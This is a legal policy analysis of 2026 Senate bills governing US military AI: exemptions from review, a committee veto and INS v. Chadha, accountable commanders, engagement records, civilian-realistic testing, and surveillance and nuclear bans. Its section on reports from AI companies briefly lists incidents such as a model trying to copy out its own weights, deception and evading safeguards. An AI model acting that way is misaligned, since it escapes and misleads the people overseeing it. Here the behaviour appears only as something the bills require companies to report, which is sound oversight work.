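The Act exempts ten categories of systems from the policy, the general duties and both reviews. They are also exempt from the testing duties, which apply only to systems the policy covers. The directive's exemptions from senior review excuse systems from fewer requirements. For example, a ship's defensive gun that skips the review must still meet the human judgment standard and go through testing.

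Most of the ten exemptions in S. 4707 come from the directive, including those for mines, unarmed aircraft and weapons that an operator guides by hand, but the bill changes some of them. The directive exempts supervised weapons that intercept attacks only for "local defense" of bases and crewed craft. S. 4707 drops those limits, so the Department might argue that a drone hunting missile launchers deep in enemy territory is intercepting an attack, even though the launchers have crews. The bill's exemption for cyber capabilities is narrower than the directive's, covering only those "reasonably judged to be non-lethal" rather than all of them.

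The exemptions are also carelessly drafted. The bill excludes systems "exempted by subsection (c)" from the duty to sort systems into levels, but the exemptions are in subsection (d). This mistake has little effect, because subsection (d) lifts the duty anyway. A more serious mistake is that subsection (d)'s list of "categories of autonomous weapon systems" includes systems "that are not weapon systems", which is a contradiction. If the Department applied that item as it probably would, targeting software could escape the reviews that the bill elsewhere requires for AI capabilities.

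### The three prohibitions

The exemptions do not lift the bill's prohibitions, which cover the same subjects as Slotkin's. The secretary could not use AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", whereas Slotkin's text bars AI from executing a launch or detonation. The Coons and Reed wording might also cover software that advises a president on whether to launch, but it doesn't mention detonation.

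Under the bill, the Department would need a warrant based on probable cause to use AI to monitor or profile someone in the United States. This limit on domestic surveillance looks much stronger than the one in Slotkin's bill, but the clause ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If that exception applies to the whole clause, the Department needs a warrant only where other law already requires one, and the prohibition adds almost nothing.

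The remaining prohibition bars autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Unlike Slotkin's version, it has no waiver, but the last of the ten exemptions makes it unclear what the prohibition forbids.

### Weapons that nobody continuously monitors

That exemption, (d)(10), covers "any weapon system" that meets three conditions:

1. a human operator does not continuously monitor it;
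2. the secretary, after completing the bill's review, finds it "safer and more reliable" for the intended use than verified alternatives that do have continuous human supervision;
3. the secretary has notified the congressional defense committees of the intended use, and none of them has objected within 30 days.

The weapons that the Act exempts lack continuous human supervision. Just Security describes them as weapons that "involve continuous human supervision", but in the Act's text those words describe the alternatives.

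The bill requires each new weapon to be compared with supervised weapons and to be better than them. The sponsors' summary is also misleading on this point. It says a manual override remains compulsory until AI reaches "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems", but the bill contains no threshold and does not use crewed weapons for the comparison. *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI*, published by Axios, repeats the phrase about a threshold.

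"Safer" is the hardest term in the comparison to interpret, because the bill doesn't specify whose safety counts or how to measure it. A drone that keeps American pilots out of danger is safer for them but may be no safer for people on the ground. The bill also doesn't cover cases in which no verified, supervised alternative exists. The secretary might then be unable to grant an exemption because there is nothing to compare the weapon with, or might claim that the weapon qualifies by default.

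An exempt weapon would no longer need an operator who can shut it off, or a new review every three years. The exemption would continue even if a safer supervised weapon became available. Slotkin's waiver, by contrast, expires after a year unless the secretary certifies the weapon again, and it requires a detailed notice with test results. The notice under (d)(10) need only describe the intended use. But Congress would receive it before the exemption took effect, whereas Slotkin's notice comes afterward.

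A weapon that nobody continuously monitors must still involve appropriate human judgment if it uses lethal force, because the prohibitions allow exceptions only in "another statute", and the exemption in (d)(10) is in the same one. Government lawyers could reconcile the two provisions by counting judgment before launch, as the Congressional Research Service does when it interprets the directive's standard, or by limiting the exemption to weapons that don't use lethal force. They would probably prefer the first reading, because (d)(10) covers "any weapon system". The exemption would then weaken the prohibition without formally changing it, because the lawyers could cite it as evidence that Congress did not consider supervision during an attack essential.

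### Whether one committee can block an exemption

Under (d)(10), an objection from any one of the four congressional defense committees (the House and Senate Armed Services and Appropriations Committees) would block the exemption. This is a legislative veto, which lets part of Congress overrule the executive without passing a law. The Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

*INS v. Chadha* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1983) concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such a decision, and the House did so in December 1975, without debate or a recorded vote. The Court ruled that the House had in effect legislated, because its resolution changed the legal position of people outside Congress. Congress can do that only by passing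 a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

A committee's objection under (d)(10) has the same defect, since the vote of a few dozen members would change what the secretary may lawfully do. The objection almost certainly could not bind the secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling against a two-chamber veto soon after *Chadha*, and that an appeals court had struck down a committee veto even before it. Defenders of the clause could argue that Congress may attach conditions to a power it grants. A lower court once accepted that argument for a one-chamber veto, but the veto struck down in *Chadha* was also a condition on a power Congress had granted.

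If a court struck down the objection clause, it would have to decide whether the rest of (d)(10) stays in force. Courts have generally removed an unconstitutional veto and kept the remaining law. The secretary could then exempt an unmonitored weapon just by notifying the committees, which is weaker than what Coons and Reed proposed. But if the court concluded that Congress would not have granted the exemption without the veto, the whole exemption would fall and the weapon would need monitoring. S. 4707 has no clause like the one in the immigration statute in *Chadha*, which directed that the rest of the law remain in force if one part failed.

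The dispute might never reach a court, since it is hard to see who could sue. A secretary might also respect an objection that has no legal force. Committee vetoes continued after the ruling as informal bargains between agencies and Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005). For example, agencies often ask committees for approval before they move money within an account. Two of the four defense committees control the Department's appropriations, so ignoring them could cost the Department money.

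Congress could instead lawfully impose what the Congressional Research Service calls a "report-and-wait" requirement. The secretary would notify the committees and then wait, perhaps for the same 30 days, while Congress decided whether to pass a law blocking the exemption, probably over a veto. Alternatively, Congress could require a new statute before anyone fields an unmonitored weapon, so the secretary would have to win the votes for it. This is close to what Chappell wanted in place of Slotkin's waiver.

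## The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act: a named commander and a record of each decision

The Coons and Reed bill makes one Pentagon official responsible for approving a weapon, but it does not name anyone who must answer for a particular strike. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on accountability for individual strikes the same day, 8 June 2026. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4697, or HALO Act, would require the secretary of defense to identify an accountable officer for each attack, or class of attacks, with a covered weapon. The weapon would also have to record enough detail for others to check afterward whether the attack followed the rules.

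Schiff consulted industry, defense experts and international humanitarian organizations, according to *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), a press release from his office. Much of the bill's text comes from Directive 3000.09, often word for word, so enacting the bill would turn those rules into law. It would also give legal force to the Department's 2020 AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, including the duties on unintended bias and auditable methods that Coons and Reed left out.

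The bill does not ban AI from making life-and-death military decisions, although the headline of The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents it as an effort to do so. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets would remain legal if an officer was accountable for it and it met the bill's design, testing and review rules.

### Which weapons the bill covers

The main rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Most of those verbs describe what targeting software such as Maven does, but the rules cover such software only if it is part of a weapon. They exempt systems that "are not weapon systems" and any covered system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. Much of the military's current use of AI therefore falls outside these rules. In Air & Space Forces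 Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank describes planners asking software to choose how to attack each target and then to build the plan of attack.

The bill may cover more weapons than intended. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage" targets by itself, while Schiff's definition says "identify, select, or engage". A person chooses the target of a fire-and-forget missile, but the missile engages it by itself, so on a literal reading the missile is autonomous as well as semi-autonomous. The definition's second sentence returns to "select and engage", which suggests that the "or" is a drafting mistake, but that word would affect which weapons need senior review.

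### Who answers for a strike

Section 3(b) requires the secretary to ensure that a "designated commander" is identified as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed". That commander must also "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

The bill defines the designated commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer" in the chain of command who has "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. In the US armed forces, operational command runs from the president and the secretary of defense, who are civilians, to a combatant commander, usually a four-star officer in charge of all forces in a region, and then down through several layers to the unit that fires. For a drone strike in Iran, the designated commander would therefore seem to be the admiral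 in charge of the whole campaign, not the lieutenant colonel who approved the strike.

"Administrative" authority, which covers matters such as training, supply and discipline, makes the problem worse because it often belongs to a different officer, who may be a general in the United States with no part in the strike. The bill doesn't specify which officer to name if both hold the same rank.

An admiral can't exercise judgment over every drone in a war, so the Department would need a workable reading of the bill. It could rely on the phrase "class of engagements", which the bill doesn't define. If the admiral approved all attacks on radar sites in one province for a month, he would be accountable for perhaps hundreds of strikes he never reviewed. Alternatively, lawyers could argue that only an officer who directs the particular weapon "exercises" authority over it, which would put the duty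 on the unit's own commander. That reading fits "ultimate control" much better, but it gives the words "highest ranking" little effect. The secretary might settle the matter in the command rules that the bill requires within 90 days of enactment. Those rules must "mirror" the chain of command for operations without such weapons, which gives some support to the reading that makes the unit commander responsible.

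One reason to name a senior officer is that the admiral's headquarters decides how many targets to strike in a day and how long anyone has to check each one. A junior officer who had thirty seconds to look at a screen would be easy to blame unfairly. But an admiral who is responsible for every attack in general may not be held accountable for any specific one. The bill could have avoided this choice by requiring the Department to name both the officer who approved the attack and the officer who set the conditions for it.

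The word "control" may also meet resistance. Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons get. He gives the example of a missile that searches for its target after launch and cannot be recalled. Horowitz considers the human judgment sufficient in this case because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator launched the missile. Whether this also counts as "ultimate control" depends on whether a commander can exercise control entirely in advance.

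The bill makes the designated commander accountable "under applicable military and international laws" but adds no offense or penalty to them, so an accountable commander is not necessarily punishable. Under the law of war, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that he knew or should have known his subordinates were committing, but an unforeseeable software fault is not a crime by a subordinate. Such a fault could cause the drone to kill a family in a tractor, and the Department could name the responsible commander the same day, without anyone having broken the law.

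The naming rule would still be useful. Just Security points out that existing law holds people responsible for military operations that use AI, but that AI can make it much harder to determine who is responsible. The rule would at least give investigators a name to start with, and that officer could not reply that the software chose the target.

### Limits on a weapon in use

Suppose a commander sends a drone into a valley for two hours to destroy tanks. The bill requires the drone to be designed to stay within the permitted time, area and set of targets. If it can't complete an attack within those limits, it must break off until an operator and a commander have assessed the problem. The directive is more lenient, since it lets a weapon continue once it has further input from an operator.

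If a tank escapes over the ridge, the drone may not widen its own search area without "explicit human authorization". For a material change or a target nobody has authorized, the designated commander must first conduct an "independent review and analysis". Extending only the search time seems to require a human's authorization but not the commander's review. If the designated commander is a four-star officer, a captain who wants to search the next valley would have to send the request up through the entire command.

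The same clause requires the commander's review before the weapon takes "actions contravening applicable law". Taken literally, this implies that a commander could approve an illegal attack. Another section forbids any use of AI that violates the law, so the phrase is probably bad drafting, not a loophole.

Operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which are the weapon's. They must also get real-time or near-real-time feedback on the "quality and sufficiency" of the data the weapon relies on. For example, an operator might learn that dust has partly obscured the drone's camera. The directive requires feedback only on the system's status. The bill also calls for clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". If that applies after launch, it could rule out Horowitz's missile.

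The most consequential design rule concerns lost communications. Under the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that, if the link failed, they could not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version dropped this rule. Schiff's bill would restore it and extend it to autonomous weapons, including those that don't use AI.

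After losing contact, a weapon may not attack individual targets, specific target groups, "or general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not previously selected. The quoted words are an addition, and how much the rule forbids depends on how they are interpreted. On a strict reading, an operator must have chosen the particular tank before the link failed, so a jammed autonomous drone would have to behave like a semi-autonomous one. On a looser reading, the operator need only have chosen "tanks", and the drone may keep searching for and attacking them. The strict reading fits the rule's purpose, because nobody can stop the drone once the link is gone. But it makes the added words redundant, since any attack on a class of targets is also an attack on an individual target. Courts and government lawyers usually try to give every phrase some effect. That favors the looser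 reading, under which the rule would forbid little.

### What the records must contain

Each covered weapon must create and maintain records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records must identify the designated commander and be detailed enough for a "post-engagement review of compliance". Reviewers could then see, for instance, that a drone classified a vehicle as a tank at 14:02 and that the operator had four seconds to object but did not.

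"Decision logic" is the hard part to record. An older program that follows written rules can log which rule it applied, but a modern image classifier produces its answer from millions of numerical settings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that such "black-box decisions" can obscure human accountability. The Department could record the image, the software version and the software's confidence in each label. Engineers could then rerun the same version on the same image and test what changes its answer. This would be valuable evidence, but it would not explain the decision the way an officer could explain theirs. The bill partly allows for this limit elsewhere, by requiring technology that is explainable only "to the greatest extent possible".

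An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it carries, and if its radio is jammed, it can't transmit them first. The bill makes no allowance for this, although it requires a yearly report on gaps in the equipment needed for tracing and forensics. It also doesn't set a period for keeping records or require anyone to review them after a strike. Just Security criticizes Schiff's proposal and the others for giving little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI.

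### Testing with civilians present

Under the directive, testers must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts. Schiff's bill would add "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions" to the test conditions. Commanders learn little about how a drone will perform over farms if it has been tested only on a range with tanks. Civilians who hear a drone may run, hide under a bridge or crowd into a truck, and software trained on footage of soldiers could mistake any of these reactions for military behavior.

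Just Security calls the bill's testing framework the most comprehensive in the Senate bills, but it has no pass mark. The weapon must be robust enough "to minimize failures", and the bill, unlike Slotkin's waiver, does not compare the weapon's errors with those of people. Testing "may include" checks on whether operators have time to think and can reject a recommendation, although Just Security lists assessments of how people and machines work together as a requirement. These checks are the most likely to expose automation bias, and the Department could skip them. A separate provision does require the Department's chief AI officer to help develop benchmarks for how well people and machines perform as a team.

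The bill also requires cybersecurity tests every quarter, and the chief AI officer's testing guidance must include an assessment in which people try to manipulate the weapon under realistic conditions. The director of operational test and evaluation would approve operational test plans for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whereas the directive limits that duty to major programs and others the director already oversees.

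### Monitoring and the incident repository

The Department of Defense already requires monitoring for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. Schiff's bill would also require monitoring for changes that call for a new legal review. If refugees moved into the valley, the drone might recognize tanks as well as ever, but lawyers would need to reconsider whether its weapon and its way of attacking were still lawful there. A weapon that changes enough would also have to pass both senior reviews again, as it must under the directive.

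All of these triggers are changes in the weapon or its circumstances. Neither a rising error rate nor a series of civilian deaths is a trigger, although either might lead someone to look for a change. This is a weakness because performance can also decline gradually (engineers call this drift), without any single event that a monitor would notice.

The testing director must maintain a central repository of operational incidents, weapon failures and "unintended weapon system behaviors", which could help reveal such patterns. One unit may regard a misidentified truck as bad luck, while an analyst with forty similar reports from different units would suspect the software. But the bill doesn't define an incident, expressly require units to report one or set a deadline for doing so.

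Congress would receive more information than under the Coons and Reed bill. Twice a year, the secretary would have to send the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees after-action reports on significant operational uses of AI, with a detailed account of critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. This requirement covers all AI that the Department uses, and the bill's exceptions don't apply to it. It would therefore cover Maven, even though the design rules don't. The bill doesn't require the Department to publish the reports.

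### What escapes senior review

Section 4 keeps the directive's two reviews and its panel of senior officials, and section 4(e) keeps its four exempt categories with some changes. The largest change is to the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which depends on intent in the directive. Schiff's bill would exempt only weapons with no "capability" to operate autonomously, so it would require review of a drone with an autonomous mode even if the Army promised never to use that mode. The directive would not.

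The bill defines autonomy loosely. If a missile counts as autonomous because it can engage a target by itself, then almost every AI-guided missile has the forbidden capability, and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers almost nothing. The senior panel might then have to review hundreds of weapons that the bill's drafters meant to exempt.

Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed craft remain exempt unless their engagement zone includes "densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure". If it does, the reviewers must certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. For example, a gun that protects an air base beside a city would have to distinguish an attacking drone from a police helicopter.

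This exception does not extend to the other exempt categories, so a gun protecting a crewed ship in a busy port would need review, but the same gun on an uncrewed vessel in that port would not. The exception also depends on how the Department intends to use the weapon. The bill doesn't make clear whether a gun exempted for use on the open sea would need review if its ship later docked in a city.

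Section 10 goes further and exempts some systems from the design rules and prohibitions as well as the review. These include mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and defenses that must intercept missiles too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Those defenses lose the exemption if death or serious injury is a foreseeable result, as it might be when debris falls on a city. The same clause also exempts "unmanned aircraft systems", though the drafters almost certainly meant defenses against them. None of these exceptions covers the testing rules, so an exempt missile defense that uses AI would still need testing, which the Coons and Reed bill would not require.

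### Forbidden uses and whistleblowers

Schiff's list of forbidden uses is longer than the lists in the Slotkin bill and the Coons and Reed bill, but it has no separate ban on lethal force without human judgment. The list concentrates on surveillance. The Department could not use AI to track the location of anyone in the United States without an individual court order or warrant, unless the Constitution or federal law required it. The Department also could not buy Americans' personal data from a source that had obtained the data in a way the bill forbids. Other agencies that receive the Department's AI products would have to follow the same rules.

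Some of the bans are very broad. The Department could not use AI to infer the religion, ethnicity or "political identity" of anyone in the world, which might stop analysts from using it to work out whether a man in Syria belongs to an extremist movement. It also could not use AI to infer emotions, even to support the health of employees who consent.

The nuclear ban forbids using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President". It therefore covers warning and advice as well as the launch itself, which goes further than Slotkin's text. The wording closely follows a sentence from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by Horowitz. That sentence concerned only nuclear weapons, but the bill gives them as one example, so its ban could apply to any presidential decision.

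The exceptions in section 10 may undo much of this. They exempt unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons from the prohibitions as well as from the weapons rules. These exceptions would cover an unarmed drone that films a march in Ohio and, arguably, a program that tracks phones by itself. The drafters seem to have copied the list from the directive, where it limits the scope of a weapons policy, and then applied it to rules about surveillance. Government lawyers who wanted to honor the ban could cite another clause, which applies it to "all activities of the Department", but lawyers who read the exceptions as allowing such surveillance would also have a serious argument.

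The whistleblower section covers everyone who develops, tests or uses AI for military or intelligence purposes, and the exceptions don't apply to it. An analyst who believed that Maven was producing bad targets could report it to oversight officials, confidentially or in some cases anonymously. The secretary would also have to set up procedures for investigating and correcting misuse.

But confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". This may mean whistleblowers can't use the process to hide their own misconduct. As written, it could also remove confidentiality for people who report crimes, who have the most reason to fear reprisal. Existing laws against reprisal would still protect them, but their superiors might learn who they were.

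### Whether the duties would slow fielding

The usual objection to rules like these is that the military needs autonomous weapons soon and each extra review delays them. Some of the strongest support for this objection comes from Horowitz, who argues that fear of bureaucracy, fed by myths about what the directive forbids, already holds back weapons whose technology is ready. He also expects that American forces in the Indo-Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications, which makes autonomy "increasingly critical". A strict lost-communications rule would disable autonomous drones in that situation.

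Yet Horowitz also gives the main reply, which is that the directive's senior review is a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should meet anyway and doesn't place an undue burden on the military services. Getting a drone to a unit six months sooner is of little use if the crew is afraid to launch it, and Horowitz adds that troops are more likely to trust a weapon that has passed the review, and so to use it well.

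That reply works well for the senior review, but Horowitz was defending the directive, which requires less than Schiff's bill. The directive does not require quarterly cybersecurity tests, engagement records or consultation with a designated commander. It also allows a waiver for urgent military need, whereas the bill allows no waivers.

The bill would cause the most disruption among weapons already in service. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the secretary would then have 180 days to review every covered weapon in use. If the secretary could not attest that a weapon met the design, testing and prohibition rules, the Department would have to "immediately cease all use" of it. Many older weapons probably keep no record of their decision logic, and units could lose them in the middle of a war. But the bill also requires a plan for each weapon that fails the review, including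 a justification, "if any", for its "continued use". The two provisions contradict each other, and a secretary who wanted to keep the weapons could treat the second as a waiver without conditions or an end date. A phased deadline for older weapons, with an explicit and temporary waiver, would address much of the objection without changing the rules on commanders and records.

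## The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act: audit and reporting for high-consequence uses

Schiff's rules on design and records apply to weapons, so they don't cover most of the software that helps staff choose targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, had introduced a bill six days earlier whose rules depend on what the military uses AI for. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4656, would require a senior official's written approval before the Department of Defense uses AI for its riskiest purposes. It would also ban most autonomous weapons unless Congress votes for them. No other lawmaker had joined the bill when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

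### Regulating the use instead of the weapon

A "high-consequence" application is any use of AI that the secretary of defense designates as carrying heightened risk. The secretary must designate five categories:

- selecting targets for a nuclear weapon, or launching or detonating one;
- supporting lethal targeting decisions, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets;
- cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Department's own systems;
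- autonomous weapons, including those an operator supervises;
- analyzing information about citizens, permanent residents and other "United States persons" inside the country.

S. 4656 would apply based on how people use a system, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies based on whether the system is a weapon and, if it is, who picks its targets. The bill would cover Maven because Maven recommends targets. A language model could be high-consequence when an analyst uses it to rank buildings for attack, but unregulated when a press officer uses it to draft a speech.

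The drawback is that a use can change while the software stays the same. An analyst with permission to summarize reports with a chatbot might start asking it which of three buildings is most likely to be the command post. Nobody would have bought or installed anything, so no reviewer would have a reason to look. On a literal reading, the new use would need approval, but the approving official would have to hear about it first.

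The bill's definition of "high-consequence" mentions decision support in time-sensitive operations, mission-critical logistics and everything relating to nuclear command and control, but the list of categories the secretary must designate includes none of them. A secretary could therefore argue that designating them is optional.

### Approval before deployment

An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior must find in writing that the application meets eight requirements. These cover testing, legal review, documentation, override procedures, fallback plans, logs, monitoring and training. Each applies only "as appropriate to the application", which lets the official decide how much of each requirement a program needs to meet.

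The bill requires testing during development and under realistic conditions, but only before a system is approved. It requires no tests afterward, and the approval never expires, whereas the Coons and Reed bill would require a new review after three years. The lack of retesting matters for commercial AI models because their makers update them often, and the version in use a year later may not be the one that testers evaluated. Just Security therefore overstates the bill when it cites it as requiring rigorous testing throughout a system's life.

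Monitoring continues after deployment. The official must ensure that "continuous monitoring mechanisms" exist, but the bill doesn't specify what they should measure, who should read the results or which results should stop the use.

The documentation rule could make up for some of this. The Department must write down the system's intended missions and environments, its known limitations and the ways it can fail, and the assumptions behind it. If the file on an image program shows that it assumes clear daylight footage, an auditor can check whether a unit has been using it at night. The logs must be good enough for "oversight, investigation, and after-action review", but Gillibrand's bill, unlike Schiff's, doesn't list what these records must contain. A log too thin to support an investigation would break the rule, but the Department might not discover this until an investigation began, because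 the bill doesn't appoint an auditor or schedule audits.

Critics disagree about whether approval from inside the Pentagon is an effective safeguard. Roberto González, the anthropologist who questioned Slotkin's bill, asked Responsible Statecraft why Congress should regulate military AI if an under secretary such as Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and a strong advocate of the technology, can approve its use in lethal targeting support or nuclear command and control. Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association supported requiring the Pentagon to explain and justify new AI tools in nuclear matters. González's objection is fair for targeting support but only partly right for nuclear weapons, because another section of the Act bans AI from selecting nuclear targets or executing a launch, and no official could approve either use. Officials could still approve software that warns of an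 incoming attack.

### Notice to Congress, and when it can be late

The secretary must notify the House and Senate Armed Services Committees at least 15 days before the "initial operational deployment of a category" of high-consequence application. The notice must describe the application and its mission, summarize the tests, set out the safeguards and limitations, and identify the accountable decision-makers and operators.

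The word "category" could leave little for this rule to cover. Targeting support is one of the bill's categories, and the military has used AI for it since at least 2019. A secretary could claim that the initial deployment happened years ago and that Congress need not be told about Maven's successor. But the notice must name the operators, which suggests that it has to cover a particular system. Gillibrand's own summary, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), also describes notice before deployment without mentioning categories. Deleting "a category of" from the bill would remove the ambiguity.

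The secretary may delay the notice until 48 hours after deployment by determining that there are "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States". Nobody else has to agree, though the notice must explain why the circumstances required the delay. If a system goes into use on 20 March, the committees would normally be notified by 5 March, but with the exception they might not be notified until 22 March. Just Security describes the exception as meant for cases where immediate disclosure could jeopardize national security, but its text doesn't mention disclosure, so a secretary could probably also use it just to deploy a system sooner.

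The exception delays only the notice. Testing, legal review and written approval must still come before deployment. Slotkin's waiver, which uses the same phrase about extraordinary circumstances, is a far larger power because it lifts a prohibition. Early notice doesn't let the committees block a deployment. They could call officials in for questions within the fifteen days, but Congress could almost never pass a law that quickly.

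### When the software is unsure

Section 4 would make it Department policy that AI "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions about force, detention and other high-consequence uses. For each approved application, the secretary would have to identify an accountable person or "chain of decision-makers". That person or chain would answer for the application as a whole, whereas the commander designated under Schiff's proposal would answer for a strike or class of strikes. If the chain is long, no particular person could end up being held responsible.

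These people must have training, the "practical ability" to override the system and, where technically feasible, information about the basis for its significant outputs. They must also have "procedures for elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review". Just Security counts this provision among the stronger ones on human judgment in the Senate bills.

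The bill would require a procedure for referring uncertain results to someone else. Suppose a program scanning drone footage flags a truck as a missile launcher with 55 percent confidence (the numbers here are invented). A unit could comply by having analysts refer every result scored below 70 percent to a senior analyst, who might check older footage, send another drone or take the truck off the target list. But the bill leaves the threshold and the choice of reviewer to the Department, and it doesn't require the unit to delay a strike until the reviewer responds. It also doesn't require the program to show a confidence score, and without one the analyst may not know that a result is uncertain.

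Suppose the truck carries water, but the program labels it a launcher with 97 percent confidence. That score reflects how well the image fits patterns the program learned in training. It is reliable only if the scene resembles the training footage, which may have contained no local water trucks. The output isn't uncertain and may not look strange, so the rule wouldn't send it to anyone. An analyst who knew the district might find a launcher there odd enough to call the output anomalous, but automation bias makes that less likely, especially when the score is high.

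The bill's other requirements do more about this kind of error. Testing might reveal that the program confuses water trucks with launchers, in which case the documentation should record the problem and training should warn operators about it. If these measures failed, the logs would at least help investigators work out what happened.

Escalation also takes time. If the program flags 1,000 vehicles and 200 score below 70 percent, reviewing those 200 at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. If 80 of the 200 are mistakes, along with 40 of the 800 that scored higher, the reviewers see only two thirds of the mistakes. Raising the threshold would send them more of the mistakes but also add hours of review.

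Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) calls the bill laudable but cites reporting in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to expand from 400 targets to 5,000. It concludes that the military will have to compromise on either speed or safeguards. At the referral rate in the example, 5,000 targets would require 1,000 reviews, which would take about 167 hours. A commander short of analysts could lower the threshold to 50 percent and still have a procedure, but the truck at 55 percent would no longer be reviewed.

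In February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 100 children, according to *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026), a press release from Senator Gillibrand's office. Gillibrand has called for an investigation, including whether AI helped select the target. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is right, a procedure for raising doubts would not have been enough, because people had already raised them and commanders did not act on them.

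### Reports from AI companies

Section 5, on model security, would require companies that supply "frontier" models (general-purpose or other large models that the secretary designates) to report certain incidents to the under secretary for research and engineering.

| Incident | Company's deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, including an attempt by the model itself to copy them out | 72 hours after discovery |
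| Foreign attempts to gain access, supply chain compromises, or tampering with training data or safety filters | 72 hours after discovery |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 7 days after discovering something likely to be material |
| Worrying behavior, such as deception, evading safeguards or unauthorized autonomous action | 7 days after discovering something likely to be material |

The Department would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services committees. Congress could therefore learn of a theft within ten days of its discovery. (The clause cites company reports "under subsection (b)", which deals with guidance. The reports are in subsection (c).)

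The Act sets no comparable deadline for reporting a strike on the wrong truck. A misidentification counts only if the system's behavior poses a significant risk to national security or to the Department's operations, personnel or systems, a list that does not include danger to civilians. The company might never learn of the mistake if the mission was classified, and a small program that only recognizes vehicles may not qualify as a frontier model.

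The security rules have attracted Republican support. In October 2026 Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which has the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who has access to their model weights, among much else, and certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate. The duties she describes fall on the companies, not on the commanders who use their models.

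### The bans, and a vote to lift one

The nuclear ban goes further than Slotkin's because it covers selecting targets as well as launching weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee left the targeting ban out of its defense bill.

The surveillance ban protects only "United States persons", so it would exclude a foreign student in Ohio, whom Slotkin's ban would cover. But it is more specific than Slotkin's about methods. The Department could not use AI to track a United States person, map their contacts, give them a threat score or build a file on them. Exceptions include identifying a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Department's people or bases. Another clause is missing some words, so it forbids using AI "solely on the basis of" protected speech without specifying what the AI must not do.

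The ban on autonomous weapons is the strictest in any of the Senate bills. The Department could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" one outside a short list of exceptions. These closely match the weapons that the directive exempts from senior review. The bill would still allow supervised guns that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming attacks, but it would ban a drone that hunts for tanks in a valley.

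The exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons, even though the ban doesn't cover them. Listing them matters because the secretary must certify that every excepted system meets conditions on testing, legal review and human judgment, and must send the certification to the defense committees 30 days before fielding. Read literally, the provision would bar the military from firing an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, even one already in its stockpile, until the secretary had certified it.

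The secretary would have to ask Congress to approve any other autonomous weapon, and explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job and how the system would distinguish civilians from fighters. The weapon would stay banned unless Congress passed a joint resolution of approval, under rules that limit Senate debate to ten hours. The approval would last three years. A joint resolution has the force of law, so this process avoids the constitutional problem with the committee objections in the Coons and Reed bill.

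The procedure needs redrafting before anyone could use it. The resolution must name the weapon and its mission, but its required wording identifies the weapon only by the date of the secretary's request. The ban also covers development, while the resolution approves only "operational deployment", so it is unclear how the Department could lawfully build and test a prototype before requesting approval.

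### What Congress and the public would learn

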